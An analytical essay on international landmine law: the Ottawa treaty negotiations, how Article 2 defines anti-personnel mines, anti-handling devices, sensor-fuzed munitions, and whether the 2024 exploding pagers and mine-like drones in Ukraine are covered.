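| Proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years | No live mines left afterwards |
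| US Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended |
| Test of 564 mines from the Volcano system | 66 failures, including 24 mines that had not armed and one dud that could still explode |
| Army study of the RAAM anti-vehicle mine, 2000 | Over 7% duds with short-duration fuses, over 10% with long-duration fuses |
| Clearance of one of seven sectors of Kuwait after the war | 1,977 unexploded American mines |

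The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time. At that rate, 118,000 mines should have left about 12 duds in the whole war, but a contractor reported 1,977 in a single sector. The Pentagon replied to GAO that the contractor had misidentified some of them. For example, the contractor had reported 746 RAAM mines when US forces had fired only 432. This is a fair objection to the RAAM count, but excluding every RAAM mine still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the predicted total. The Pentagon offered no count of its own. Its mine programme manager had visited the clearance operation in 1992 and thought the operation's records thorough and accurate. Some experts suggested to GAO that US forces might have used many more mines than they reported.

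The treaty's 30-day limit is much easier to meet than the Pentagon's claim. The 1,977 duds were less than 2 per cent of the mines reportedly used, and both that figure and the manual's 2–5 per cent are well within the 10 per cent allowed. But GAO had no figures for Iraq or the other Kuwaiti sectors, so the wartime failure rate could have been several times higher. The worst result in the table, for RAAM, would exceed 10 per cent, but the limit does not apply to anti-vehicle mines.

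It is harder to tell whether American mines met the 120-day limit. Proving-ground tests suggest that they met it comfortably, but the Pentagon office in charge of the mines reported those results, and army manuals warn that the mines become less reliable on sand, slopes and snow. The duds in Kuwait do not show whether the mines met the limit, because an unexploded mine may have a dead battery. Some of the contractor's staff said that mines had exploded without apparent cause, perhaps because of the heat, more than a year after the war. These mines were dangerous to the people clearing them, but they might not have responded to a footstep. None of this evidence concerns Russian, Chinese or Pakistani mines.

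### Booby traps and the objects they may not use

Both versions of Protocol II forbid armies to attach booby traps to, or associate them with:

- internationally recognised protective emblems, signs or signals
- sick, wounded or dead people
- graves and burial or cremation sites
- medical facilities, equipment, supplies or transport
- children's toys and portable products made for children's feeding, health, hygiene, clothing or education
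- food or drink
- kitchen utensils and appliances, except at military sites
- clearly religious objects
- historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage
- animals or their carcasses

Many of the listed objects are things people touch because they are hungry or approach to help someone. Doors are not on the list, so a soldier may still rig a shotgun to the door of an abandoned barracks, subject to the general rules on protecting civilians. In 1827, Parliament banned English landowners from rigging a barn in much the same way.

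The 1996 protocol separately forbids booby traps and other devices in the form of apparently harmless portable objects that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". An exploding pen is one example. The 1980 version of this rule covered only booby traps, and only those built to explode when someone disturbed or approached them.

"Other devices" are a separate category, which the 1996 text defines as hand-placed munitions and devices, including improvised bombs, that are set off manually, by remote control or automatically after a delay. Many are therefore command-detonated. The 1996 negotiators also extended the list of protected objects to them.

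### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, about 3,000 pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded. Sari (2024) notes in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps* that the attack has been widely attributed to Israel. Israel is a party to Amended Protocol II, which also covers conflicts with armed groups, as the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* explains.

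Whether the pagers were booby traps depends on what set them off. If a radio signal only made the pager beep, and the charge exploded when someone pressed a button to read the message, the pager was a booby trap, because the victim triggered it by performing an apparently safe act. If the signal itself detonated the charge, whatever the person carrying it was doing, the pager was remotely controlled and looks more like an "other device". But "other devices" must be placed by hand, and pagers are handed out to users rather than laid in position like roadside bombs. That requirement may mainly exclude munitions delivered by aircraft or artillery, in which case handing out pagers could be enough.

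This classification would have been decisive under the 1980 text, which did not forbid portable objects detonated by remote control. It matters much less under the 1996 text, where the ban covers both categories. It is also a poor guide to how carefully the attacker chose the victims, since whoever set off thousands of pagers at once could hardly have seen who was holding each one.

The main dispute is over the words "designed and constructed". Sari and another law professor, Stefan Talmon, argue that the ban does not apply because whoever made the bombs modified existing pagers. Lucas Roorda replies in Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024) that this reading creates a gap that conflicts with the protocol's purpose. In Giacomo's *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (2024), Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group saw a "strong basis" for concluding that Israel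 had broken the rule.

The wording gives Sari and Talmon some support, because the protocol's definition of a booby trap covers devices "designed, constructed or adapted" to kill, while its ban on portable objects omits "adapted". Roorda has the better argument about purpose, since a pager with explosive added later is just as dangerous to a child who picks it up as one built around a bomb. If the makers hid explosive in finished pagers, the text leaves it unclear whether the ban applies, but if they planned the explosive into the pagers from the start, the argument from modification fails. The Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* reaches no firm conclusion on the attack's legality without more facts.

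## How did the 1997 ban come about?

Six non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992, more than three years before diplomats adopted Amended Protocol II in May 1996. Its coordinator, Jody Williams, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) that refugee agencies, medical charities and development groups had all rearranged their work around mines because they had to. They concluded that the only remedy was to get rid of the weapon.

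### The evidence from the field

Until then, most governments had treated mines as ordinary, lawful and useful weapons. Data from field hospitals did much to change that, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), a comparison of several weapons campaigns. Reports by the ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights used the data to show how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries, the extent of which nobody had known. Campaigners added photographs of people who had lost limbs and counted the economic costs, including fields that nobody could farm and years of care for survivors who struggled to earn a living.

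Clearance was also slow. Mozambique may have had as many as three million mines left in 1997, and deminers had removed 30,000 in five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. At that rate, clearing three million mines would have taken 500 years.

Some of the campaign's claims were open to challenge. Finland disputed the widely used statistics on the spread of mines, and Rosert and Sauer write that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". But even the United States, which wanted to keep some of its mines, accepted the campaign's broad account of the harm. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) refused to sign the treaty but said that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people each year.

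### Canada's invitation

In January 1996, before that year's review failed, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland began meeting the ICRC and the ICBL to look for another route, according to Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*. Williams remembers the early meetings between campaigners and pro-ban governments as tentative, because some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the process and weaken the ban.

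Canada held a conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, with fifty states taking full part and another 24 sending observers. The participants signed a declaration in favour of a ban treaty at the earliest possible date. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended his closing speech by inviting every government to come back before the end of 1997 to sign such a treaty.

Axworthy had not warned the governments in the room about his invitation. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), an account by two members of the ICRC's negotiating team, reports that it surprised them, although the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC's president and the ICBL supported him immediately. According to Williams, even the firmest supporters of a ban were "horrified". But the governments had just endorsed a declaration calling for a treaty as soon as possible, so they could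 hardly object to a date.

The United States objected. Its officials had wanted any declaration from Ottawa to be non-binding, and they regarded deadlines as artificial. In January 1997 the Clinton administration decided to seek a ban only through the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 61 states that included Russia and China. The conference also worked by consensus, and its members did not agree that year to open formal negotiations on a ban.

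### From Vienna to Brussels

Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban vigorously, though many of those that voted in favour later declined to sign one.

Austria revised its draft twice as governments discussed it. At a meeting in Vienna in February 1997, delegates from 111 governments considered how long states should have to clear their land. The draft allowed five years, with a possible two more. Some delegates pointed out that the worst-affected countries would need decades, and would break the treaty because they were poor and heavily mined. Another suggestion was that states should fence their minefields and clear them without a strict timetable. Britain later asked for an exception for land of little economic value where civilians were at minimal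 risk, with the Falkland Islands in mind.

The ICRC thought that a promise to clear mines "as soon as possible" would remove the urgency. It proposed a ten-year deadline that states could apply to extend, and the final treaty took this approach. A state that needs more time must explain why, and the other parties vote on the request.

Belgium hosted the last big preparatory meeting, in Brussels in June. Of the 156 states attending, 97 signed a declaration that supported a comprehensive ban and sent the Austrian draft to Oslo for negotiation. Under Norway's rules for the Oslo conference, only states that had formally supported this declaration could vote. Russia and India could attend as observers but could not block anything, and China stayed away.

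### Oslo and the American demands

The conference opened on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, whose visits to Angola and Bosnia had drawn media attention to mine victims. Ninety states took full part, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. Unlike in the CCW, an objector therefore needed about a third of the voters on its side to block a decision.

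Jacob Selebi of South Africa, who chaired the conference, never held a vote. According to Velin's conference report, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), he and his deputies had at least 57 amendments to get through, so they judged where most delegations stood and moved on. African states made up about a third of the participants, which Velin reports was enough to deny any concession to the United States a two-thirds majority.

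The United States had announced only on 18 August that it would take part. Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* reports that US aims included an exception for Korea, a changed definition of an anti-personnel mine, a delay and stronger verification. At Oslo the United States also wanted a right to withdraw if attacked. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, gives a slightly different list, which omits verification and includes a right to sign with reservations, which are statements exempting a state from parts of a treaty.

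Delegates argued at length over Korea. The United States proposed exempting activities in support of a United Nations command where an armistice was in force, which in practice meant the border between the two Koreas. Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines lay in marked strips where no civilians lived. If so, they caused little of the harm the treaty was meant to end. The military argument was weaker than he made it sound. *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted James Hollingsworth, the retired American general who had designed the strategy for defending Seoul, as calling the mines "more or less a nuisance" and reported his view that an attacker could easily remove them.

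Most governments at Oslo refused mainly because they wanted no exceptions. If the ban exempted one dangerous border, other states would ask for the same treatment. The worry was realistic, since Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security and territory were "seriously menaced".

The proposed change of definition concerned three American anti-tank systems that include anti-personnel mines. The anti-personnel mines lie around the anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. Because the treaty permits anti-handling devices on anti-vehicle mines, the United States proposed that a device "near" such a mine should count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator told Velin that the idea was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Other countries' delegations asked what "near" meant.

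Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems and banned America's. He was right about the effect, but the permitted systems used anti-handling devices, which are supposed to react only to tampering, whereas the American systems included anti-personnel mines, which could kill a person walking past.

When the Korean exception failed, the American delegation asked to defer parts of the treaty for nine years while the Pentagon developed alternatives to landmines. The Spokesman-Review calculated that this could delay compliance for as long as 19 years, but that figure applies only to clearing mines from the ground, for which the treaty already allowed ten years. The ban on using mines would have begun after nine years.

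Negotiators probably came closest to a compromise on a grace period, which Japan also wanted. Delegates considered one that any state could use, but the Americans thought the wording did not give them enough, and the idea lapsed. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton about dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the governments most committed to a ban denounced the idea. A senior American official complained to Salon (1997) that delegates in Oslo had treated it as immoral to suggest that a country needed time to prepare.

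The conference adopted almost the opposite of the withdrawal rule the United States wanted. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is fighting a war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Some governments had argued since the Vienna meeting that states were most likely to leave during a war, when the rules mattered most.

Verification was the one American demand that the conference partly met. Germany and Australia also wanted firmer checks. Mexico at first opposed verification altogether, and many states thought an intrusive system would cost too much. The conference settled on annual reports and fact-finding missions.

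On 16 September the United States obtained a 24-hour suspension of the conference for more consultations, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). It found too little support and withdrew. The other delegations agreed the text on 17 September and formally adopted it the next day. A retired general quoted in Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* explained Clinton's decision by saying that he "couldn't take on the Chiefs", meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. Clinton said that the Chiefs had modified their position three times.

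Because of the refusals, the United States, the treaty's most powerful potential member, did not join. Russia, China, India and others were also staying out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*, the countries with no intention of signing held more than half the world's population. One senior source complained to Velin that the text amounted to telling such countries "to go away".

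Concessions would probably not have brought in many of the countries that stayed out. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, even if the conference weakened the text considerably for the Americans. The conference therefore had to choose between accepting several exceptions to bring in the United States and adopting a treaty without them that the United States would not sign. On the day he refused to sign, Clinton still moved away from the old American policy by ordering the Pentagon to develop alternatives to the mines by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea. American policy changed several times afterwards.

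### What the treaty requires

Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The table compares the treaty with Austria's first draft. The deadlines run from the date the treaty takes effect for each state.

| Subject | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
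| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible extra year | Four years |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible extra two | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten |
| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events threaten the state's supreme interests | Six months' notice, and never before the end of a war the state is then fighting |
| Reservations | Not allowed | Not allowed |
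| Ratifications needed | 40 | 40 |

States may keep some mines to train deminers and test equipment, but only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Negotiators could not agree on a figure. Several governments said they understood the phrase to mean one or two thousand, while Germany spoke of "thousands, not tens of thousands".

The treaty also requires states "in a position to do so" to help with clearance and with the care of survivors. Each party must use its own laws, including criminal penalties, to stop violations on its territory. Switzerland wanted to go further and require every party to prosecute any of its nationals who used mines or ordered their use, but the conference did not adopt this. Colombia and the ICBL had hoped that the treaty would expressly bind rebel groups, as the 1996 protocol does, but it applies to them only through governments' duty to suppress violations.

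Williams thinks the Oslo talks may have been the first to end with a treaty stronger than the draft they started from. The final text did strengthen the help for survivors, and it applied the clearance deadline to all mined areas instead of only defined minefields. But it also gave states four years to destroy their stockpiles instead of three.

The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, and 122 states signed in two days, although Williams counts 121, as do Maslen and Herby. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's Library of Parliament calls this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty.

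More states signed the treaty than campaigners had expected. In a speech published by Human Rights Watch (2011), one of the campaign's leaders recalled that most of them had hoped only to keep the 89 states that adopted the text at Oslo. After the ICBL and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, campaigners met ministers instead of junior embassy staff. The prize probably helped, but it can't account for the whole increase, because some of the governments observing at Oslo were already close to signing.

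### Why it succeeded

People who took part tend to credit the alliance between campaigners and governments. The Human Rights Watch speech calls civil society the "driving force", and Williams argues that governments would never have acted without the public pressure the ICBL created. Collins (1998), in *The Ottawa Process*, also considers the partnership between NGOs and small and medium-sized states crucial. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, examine whether campaigners could repeat the success with autonomous weapons. They suggest that the landmine's modest military value may have mattered most, because it kept the opposition relatively weak.

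The rule's simplicity helped at Oslo. Because the conference had granted no exceptions, it could refuse each new request on principle, without having to compare Korea's border with Venezuela's. Fifty governments declared support for a ban in 1996 before they had settled what it would cover, but Horowitz and Macdonald are only partly right that states agreed on a ban first and a definition later. Austria's first draft already contained a definition, and the definition's wording was one of the hardest subjects of the following year.

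Photographs and hospital data made the victims visible, and Diana's visits made many more people aware of them. Stuart Maslen told the Mail & Guardian that people had previously discussed mines in military terms and that she "did concentrate people's minds" on the human side. Richard Price, a political scientist whose work Rosert and Sauer draw on, emphasizes that campaigners compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which also kill indiscriminately. But public horror had not been enough to ban naval mines in 1907.

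The evidence that the forum mattered is stronger, because the Geneva and Oslo negotiations were only 16 months apart and the weapon, the injuries and the campaign were much the same at both. Governments produced technical standards in Geneva, where every party had a veto, and a ban in Oslo, where none did. Maslen and Herby see Oslo as a return to an older way of making the laws of war, without a consensus rule. However, changing the forum also changed who took part. It allowed willing states to bind themselves, but not Russia or China.

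It is harder to judge how much the military value of mines mattered, because opinions of it were changing. Rosert and Sauer write that armies had considered mines efficient and indispensable until studies showed that they had little effect on the outcome of wars. If so, campaigners partly created the weak opposition that Horowitz and Macdonald describe, by persuading governments that they could manage without the weapon. But India, Pakistan, South Korea, Turkey and Finland, which each had a border they thought they might need to defend with mines, did not sign in 1997. By contrast, the Arms Control Association noted that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own, and many of them were giving up a weapon they had little reason to use.

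## Which triggers did the treaties ban, and which did they leave legal?

The Oslo conference refused every exception the United States asked for, so which mines the Mine Ban Treaty bans depends on its definition of an anti-personnel mine. Article 2 defines such a mine by whether a person sets it off, regardless of how precise its trigger is or how soon it becomes inactive. Governments have disagreed since 1997 about how this applies to mines intended for vehicles.

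### Article 2, phrase by phrase

The treaty bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill someone. The ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019) examines this wording to determine which home-made bombs it covers.

A mine has to be a munition intended to be placed under, on or near the ground "or other surface area". The ICRC takes "munition" to mean a complete device with an explosive charge, whoever made it. Several governments at Oslo wanted to be sure that the definition covered improvised bombs. Maslen and Herby report that, on Australia's initiative, negotiators accepted that an explosive device adapted to work as an anti-personnel mine counts as one.

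"Presence, proximity or contact" covers a footstep on a pressure plate, a tug on a tripwire and, in rare designs, body heat. The ICRC notes that contact means touching, so the victim need not disturb the mine.

These words leave out a mine that an operator fires from a distance, because the operator sets it off rather than the victim. Docherty, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, attributes the difference in treatment to control, since no operator controls when a victim-activated mine explodes or whom it kills. The best-known mine that can be fired by an operator is the Claymore, an American mine that throws metal fragments in one direction. Human Rights Watch (2015) described many sightings of a similar type, the MON series, in eastern Ukraine. Soldiers can fire these mines on command, which the treaty allows, or fit them with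 a pull, tension-release or seismic fuze, which it forbids. A state that has joined the treaty can therefore own Claymores, but its soldiers may not attach tripwires to them.

Australia also proposed an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference rejected it, partly because nobody believed such a mine existed or was under development. If the proposal had passed, a manufacturer could now argue that its mine was exempt because its sensor was good enough. Under the adopted text, a mine that could recognise enemy soldiers perfectly would still be illegal.

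### Why "primarily" was dropped

The 1996 definition of an anti-personnel mine in Amended Protocol II covers only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC had strongly opposed the word "primarily" because it feared that a government could claim some other main purpose for what was clearly an anti-personnel mine.

Germany and more than 20 other delegations said in 1996 that they meant something narrower, declaring that a vehicle mine should not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it had an anti-handling device. Austria repeated this when it joined the protocol in 1998, in a declaration recorded by Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

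At the Vienna meeting of February 1997, governments were about evenly divided over whether to keep the 1996 wording. Austria's next draft removed "primarily" and dealt with anti-handling devices in a separate sentence. Sweden and Britain were uneasy about having two definitions in force, but the change survived. Norway later explained that the change had widened the ban to cover any mine that functions as an anti-personnel mine, even one meant mainly to destroy vehicles.

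### The anti-handling clause

The extra sentence applies to mines designed to be set off by a vehicle "as opposed to a person". If such a mine has an anti-handling device, it does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped", so it stays outside the ban.

Article 2 excludes vehicle mines from the treaty without requiring that they lack anti-handling devices or deactivate themselves. Sauer mistakenly writes that the exclusion covers only vehicle mines without anti-handling devices. He also suggests that the PARM, a German vehicle mine, is compatible with the treaty because it deactivates itself after a time.

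The definition of an anti-handling device does limit the clause. The device must be there to protect the mine, and it must go off when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". In Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation at Oslo, describes how the word "intentionally" was added. Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb". Norway wanted "intentionally" as well, and its supporters said repeatedly that a vehicle mine which explodes after an innocent act should count as an anti-personnel mine. Britain accepted the word the next day. Australia later asked the full conference to recognise a clear consensus on the point, and no delegation objected.

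Goose was a campaigner with a stake in this reading, but Maslen and Herby, who were there for the ICRC, support much of it. They write that several states invoked a "doctrine of the innocent act", under which a mechanism that fires when merely touched is not an anti-handling device.

The doctrine is hard to apply, and the technical experts who met in 2001 could not agree on any design standard for these devices. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) describes one design in which a ball bearing rolls inside a metal cage and completes an electrical circuit when the mine moves. The circuit closes whether a soldier is trying to disarm the mine or a child is picking it up.

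Austria and Belgium said that their mines would respond only to more force than an unintentional act could produce. France argued that nobody could remove one of its mines unintentionally, because the mine was buried. That argument is reasonable for a buried mine but does not apply to one lying on the surface. According to Human Rights Watch, governments had not published the technical details needed to check such assurances.

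### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

A bigger dispute concerns the main fuze. Some vehicle mines have a tilt rod, an upright pole that fires the mine when a tank pushes it over. Others use a tripwire, a pressure plate that needs less than 150 kilograms to set it off, or a break wire that fires the mine when it snaps. A person can set off any of these by accident.

The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collected governments' positions on whether the treaty bans such mines. It listed 22 states as saying it does, although one of them, Croatia, had only agreed to discuss the question. It listed another six that disagreed or wanted to deal with the subject in the CCW. Most of the treaty's members were on neither list.

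The disagreement is over the word "designed". France argued that a weapon's design, not its effects, defines it, so a mine meant for vehicles is not an anti-personnel mine. Britain accepted that the treaty bans a mine if it is designed even partly to be set off by a person. But it refused to read "designed to" as "capable of", because almost any munition might explode at a person's touch in rare circumstances.

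The ICRC replied that a mine that goes off easily when a person touches it is designed to do so, whatever its maker intended or wrote on the label. The ICRC also thought the opposite reading led to an absurd result, since it would be illegal to kill someone with a small mine but legal to kill the same person with a much larger one.

The ICRC's reading is more convincing for tripwires and tilt rods, because removing "primarily" would have achieved little if a mine's main purpose still decided its status. Britain's worry about "capable of" is also fair, and the ICRC partly accommodates it by referring to mines that are "easily detonated" by a person. But those words are not in the treaty, and states have never agreed how easily a person must be able to detonate a mine for it to be banned. Canada proposed that pressure-activated vehicle mines should not be set off by less than 150 kilograms,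 and Zambia put the same figure into its law.

Governments differed less in practice than in their legal arguments. Britain told the other parties that tilt rods, tripwires and break wires were unacceptable on anti-tank mines. In 2001 Sweden prohibited its soldiers from taking two types of vehicle mine out of storage without first removing the tripwires. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service, and Slovakia began destroying almost 9,000. Slovenia had 8,228 mines that could be set off by either pressure or a tilt rod. Its defence ministry said soldiers would attach the rods only in exceptional cases, when they expected tanks.

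### The talks that ended in 2006

Japan and Sweden preferred to discuss vehicle mines in the CCW, where Russia, China and the United States also took part. Delegates spent years on proposals to make the mines detectable, limit how long they stayed active, restrict sensitive fuzes, and fence and record minefields. In March 2004, a group of UN agencies working on mine clearance told them that deminers could not use dogs where vehicle mines had tripwires, break wires or tilt rods.

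According to Moyes, the parties never agreed on how much harm vehicle mines did, whether undetectable ones were much more useful to an army, or whether the proposed rules would help. Some would not use the term "anti-vehicle mines". The strongest proposals all met opposition, which was enough to block them under the consensus rule. In 2006 some states settled for a political declaration that was not legally binding, so vehicle mines remained under the weaker rules of 1996.

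### Better sensors or fewer civilians?

Moyes thought that even the rejected proposals would have been inadequate. He argued in 2012 that a victim-activated weapon can be kept from striking civilians only if its trigger does not respond to them or they stay away from it. He thought a sufficiently discriminating trigger would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to make, because weight is a poor guide to whether a vehicle is military and heat may not be much better.

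Moyes was not optimistic about that either. Fences and signs deteriorate during a war, and people who need to use a road may ignore them. Soldiers may lose their records or never make any. A limit on a mine's active life fully protects civilians only if they stay away until that period ends. He particularly objected to the compromise in the CCW proposals, which would have restricted some mines to marked or monitored areas but allowed others on ground that civilian vehicles still used.

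Sauer argues for better triggers, using the example of the PARM, the German roadside mine with a fibre-optic cable. It fires an armour-piercing warhead sideways into a passing tank, and soldiers cannot switch it off remotely. He imagines a successor that would also check a vehicle's shape, heat and sound, and that soldiers could turn on and off over an encrypted network.

Sauer argues that adding more sensors and a remote switch to the existing mine would give people more control over it. The existing mine already selects its own target, and armies may lawfully use it. More sensors would make it easier to foresee what the mine will hit. With a remote switch, soldiers could let their own side through and clear the mines more easily afterwards. Sauer leaves open whether the mine should disable itself if it loses contact with its operators.

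Sauer has a good answer to Moyes for tanks. A heavy lorry may weigh enough to set off the old mine, but it has no turret or tracks, and hardly any civilians drive tanks. The answer is weaker for supply trucks and pickups, because armies also want to stop these and civilian ones look much the same. Even an excellent tank detector would not register that a bus had stopped beside the tank, or that the crew was trying to surrender. An operator could intervene in those cases only if they were watching and the connection still worked.

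An army could in principle use both sensors and fencing, and the fencing would reduce the remaining risk. But a mine like the PARM works by ambush, and a fence and warning signs would reveal its position to the enemy, so an army that wants to use one has a strong reason to rely on the sensors alone.

The old PARM may also have a legal problem that Sauer does not discuss. Human Rights Watch classified it in 2002 as a break-wire mine, and in 2003 Germany concluded in a paper for the CCW that nobody could design a break wire that people would not set off. Sauer describes a cable that responds to a tank's weight, which sounds safer, but he adds that tracked vehicles tend to destroy the cable, which also triggers the mine. If a person could break the cable by accident, the PARM would be a banned anti-personnel mine under Germany's stated position. The successor Sauer imagines would avoid this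 problem as long as it fired only when all its sensors detected a target.

### An exemption for weapons that find their own targets

The Mine Ban Treaty makes no allowance for a more discriminating trigger, but the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases smaller explosive submunitions, each weighing less than 20 kilograms. The convention bans these weapons but excludes from its definition any munition that meets all of the following conditions:

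- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

Diplomats wrote this exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons. An artillery crew fires a shell towards an area where it expects armoured vehicles. The shell's submunitions search the ground as they fall and fire when they detect something that matches their target profile. The crew decides where and when to fire, but nobody selects the particular vehicle.

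The exemption therefore sets a legal threshold for a kind of autonomy. One munition can attack at most nine objects, since it may carry no more than nine submunitions and each may engage only one. The minimum weight rules out large numbers of small, cheap submunitions, and the last two conditions are meant to prevent duds from staying dangerous the way mines do. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, both artillery shells, carry two submunitions each. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb, carries ten canisters with four warheads in each, so it exceeds the limit whether one counts canisters or warheads.

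Most of the conditions limit the damage from a sensor's mistakes but do little to prevent them. The convention does not require the "target object" to be military, and it sets no maximum rate of false alarms. It also does not specify how reliable self-destruction must be, whereas the 1996 protocol does so for anti-personnel mines. A submunition that often mistook buses for armoured vehicles could still meet the conditions, although the general rules on distinction and precautions would restrict its use. The convention also does not limit how many of the shells an army can fire.

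The convention "does not apply to mines", so a manufacturer cannot use the exemption to make an anti-personnel mine legal by adding the same electronics.

### A mine that listens for footsteps

Russia's POM-3 is a modern anti-personnel mine with some of the features that people propose for making such weapons safer. Ukrainian bomb technicians found one near Kharkiv in March 2022. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that rockets deliver the mine and a seismic sensor detects someone approaching. The explosive charge then jumps 1 to 1.5 metres into the air and bursts, throwing fragments that can kill up to about 16 metres away. If nobody comes near, the mine destroys itself after a set period.

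The POM-3's sensor can reportedly distinguish people from animals. This makes the mine more selective than one with a pressure plate, but the people who can trigger it include civilians such as farmers. A person's proximity sets it off, so it clearly meets the definition in Article 2, even though it has a self-destruct mechanism. A mine with a seismic sensor that responded only to tanks would fall outside that definition, so the target profile matters more than the kind of sensor.

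Russia has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it is bound by Amended Protocol II of 1996. Under the protocol, the POM-3 could be a lawful type of mine if it contains enough metal for detectors to find and meets the limits on active life. Human Rights Watch, however, considers all anti-personnel mines illegal under the law of war because they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. That view is hard to reconcile with the protocol, which regulates how armies may use such mines.

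### A drone waiting by the road

Both sides in Ukraine use small explosive drones that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road* describes Russian drones that land next to a road, sometimes miles behind the front, wait for a vehicle, then take off and hit it. Ukrainian soldiers think of this as mining. NV's *Ukraine faces Russia's new mine-laying drone strategy* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian battalion's buggy ran into a drone left on a road, but the drone exploded too early to hurt anyone.

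Whether such a drone is legally a mine depends on what makes it attack.

| What happens when someone passes | Probable status under the Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|
| A pilot sees them on camera and launches the drone | Not a mine, because a human operator decides to attack |
| A sensor detects a person and the drone explodes on the ground | Banned as an anti-personnel mine |
| A sensor detects a vehicle and the drone explodes on the ground, with no risk that a person could set it off | A vehicle mine, which the treaty allows |
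| The drone detects a person, takes off without a pilot and attacks | Unsettled |

The piloted version resembles a Claymore fired on command. It may also fall outside the 1996 rules on "other devices", because those rules cover only hand-placed weapons and the drone flies into position. The general rules on attacks would still apply to the pilot.

Drones that lie on the ground until a sensor sets them off may already be in use. A Ukrainian bomb disposal specialist told Euromaidan Press, in *Every object is a maybe*, that Russian forces were fitting munitions and drones with motion sensors, seismic sensors and triggers that respond to touch. The negotiators at Oslo accepted that adapted devices count as anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC looks at how a device normally functions once someone has built or modified it. On that reading, adding a sensor that responds to people turns a drone into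 an anti-personnel mine, even if the manufacturer designed it to fly into a target.

On a drone meant for vehicles, a trigger that fires at the first touch would not qualify as an anti-handling device under the doctrine that states invoked at Oslo, even if its makers called it one. People are likely to pick up an abandoned drone, and that innocent act would set off the trigger.

The hardest case is a drone that waits on the ground, detects a person and then takes off to attack without a pilot. It is arguably a mine, because somebody has left an explosive device on the ground and a passer-by's presence sets off the attack. Movement before the explosion does not by itself exclude it, since the charge in a POM-3 mine also leaves the ground first. But a mine's charge rises only a metre or so before bursting, while a drone may chase someone for hundreds of metres, and could lose them and attack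 somebody else. At that point it has more in common with a drone that searches from the air, which nobody would call a mine but which might well fit the expert group's draft definition of an autonomous weapon.

The treaty's purpose supports covering the waiting drone, which endangers a passing civilian in the same way as a mine. The wording is less clear, because Article 2 requires a person's presence, proximity or contact to explode the device, and here their presence only starts a flight that ends in an explosion. A state could plausibly argue that the ban does not cover these drones. It would have a stronger case under the 1996 protocol, where it could say it had "primarily designed" them to attack vehicles.

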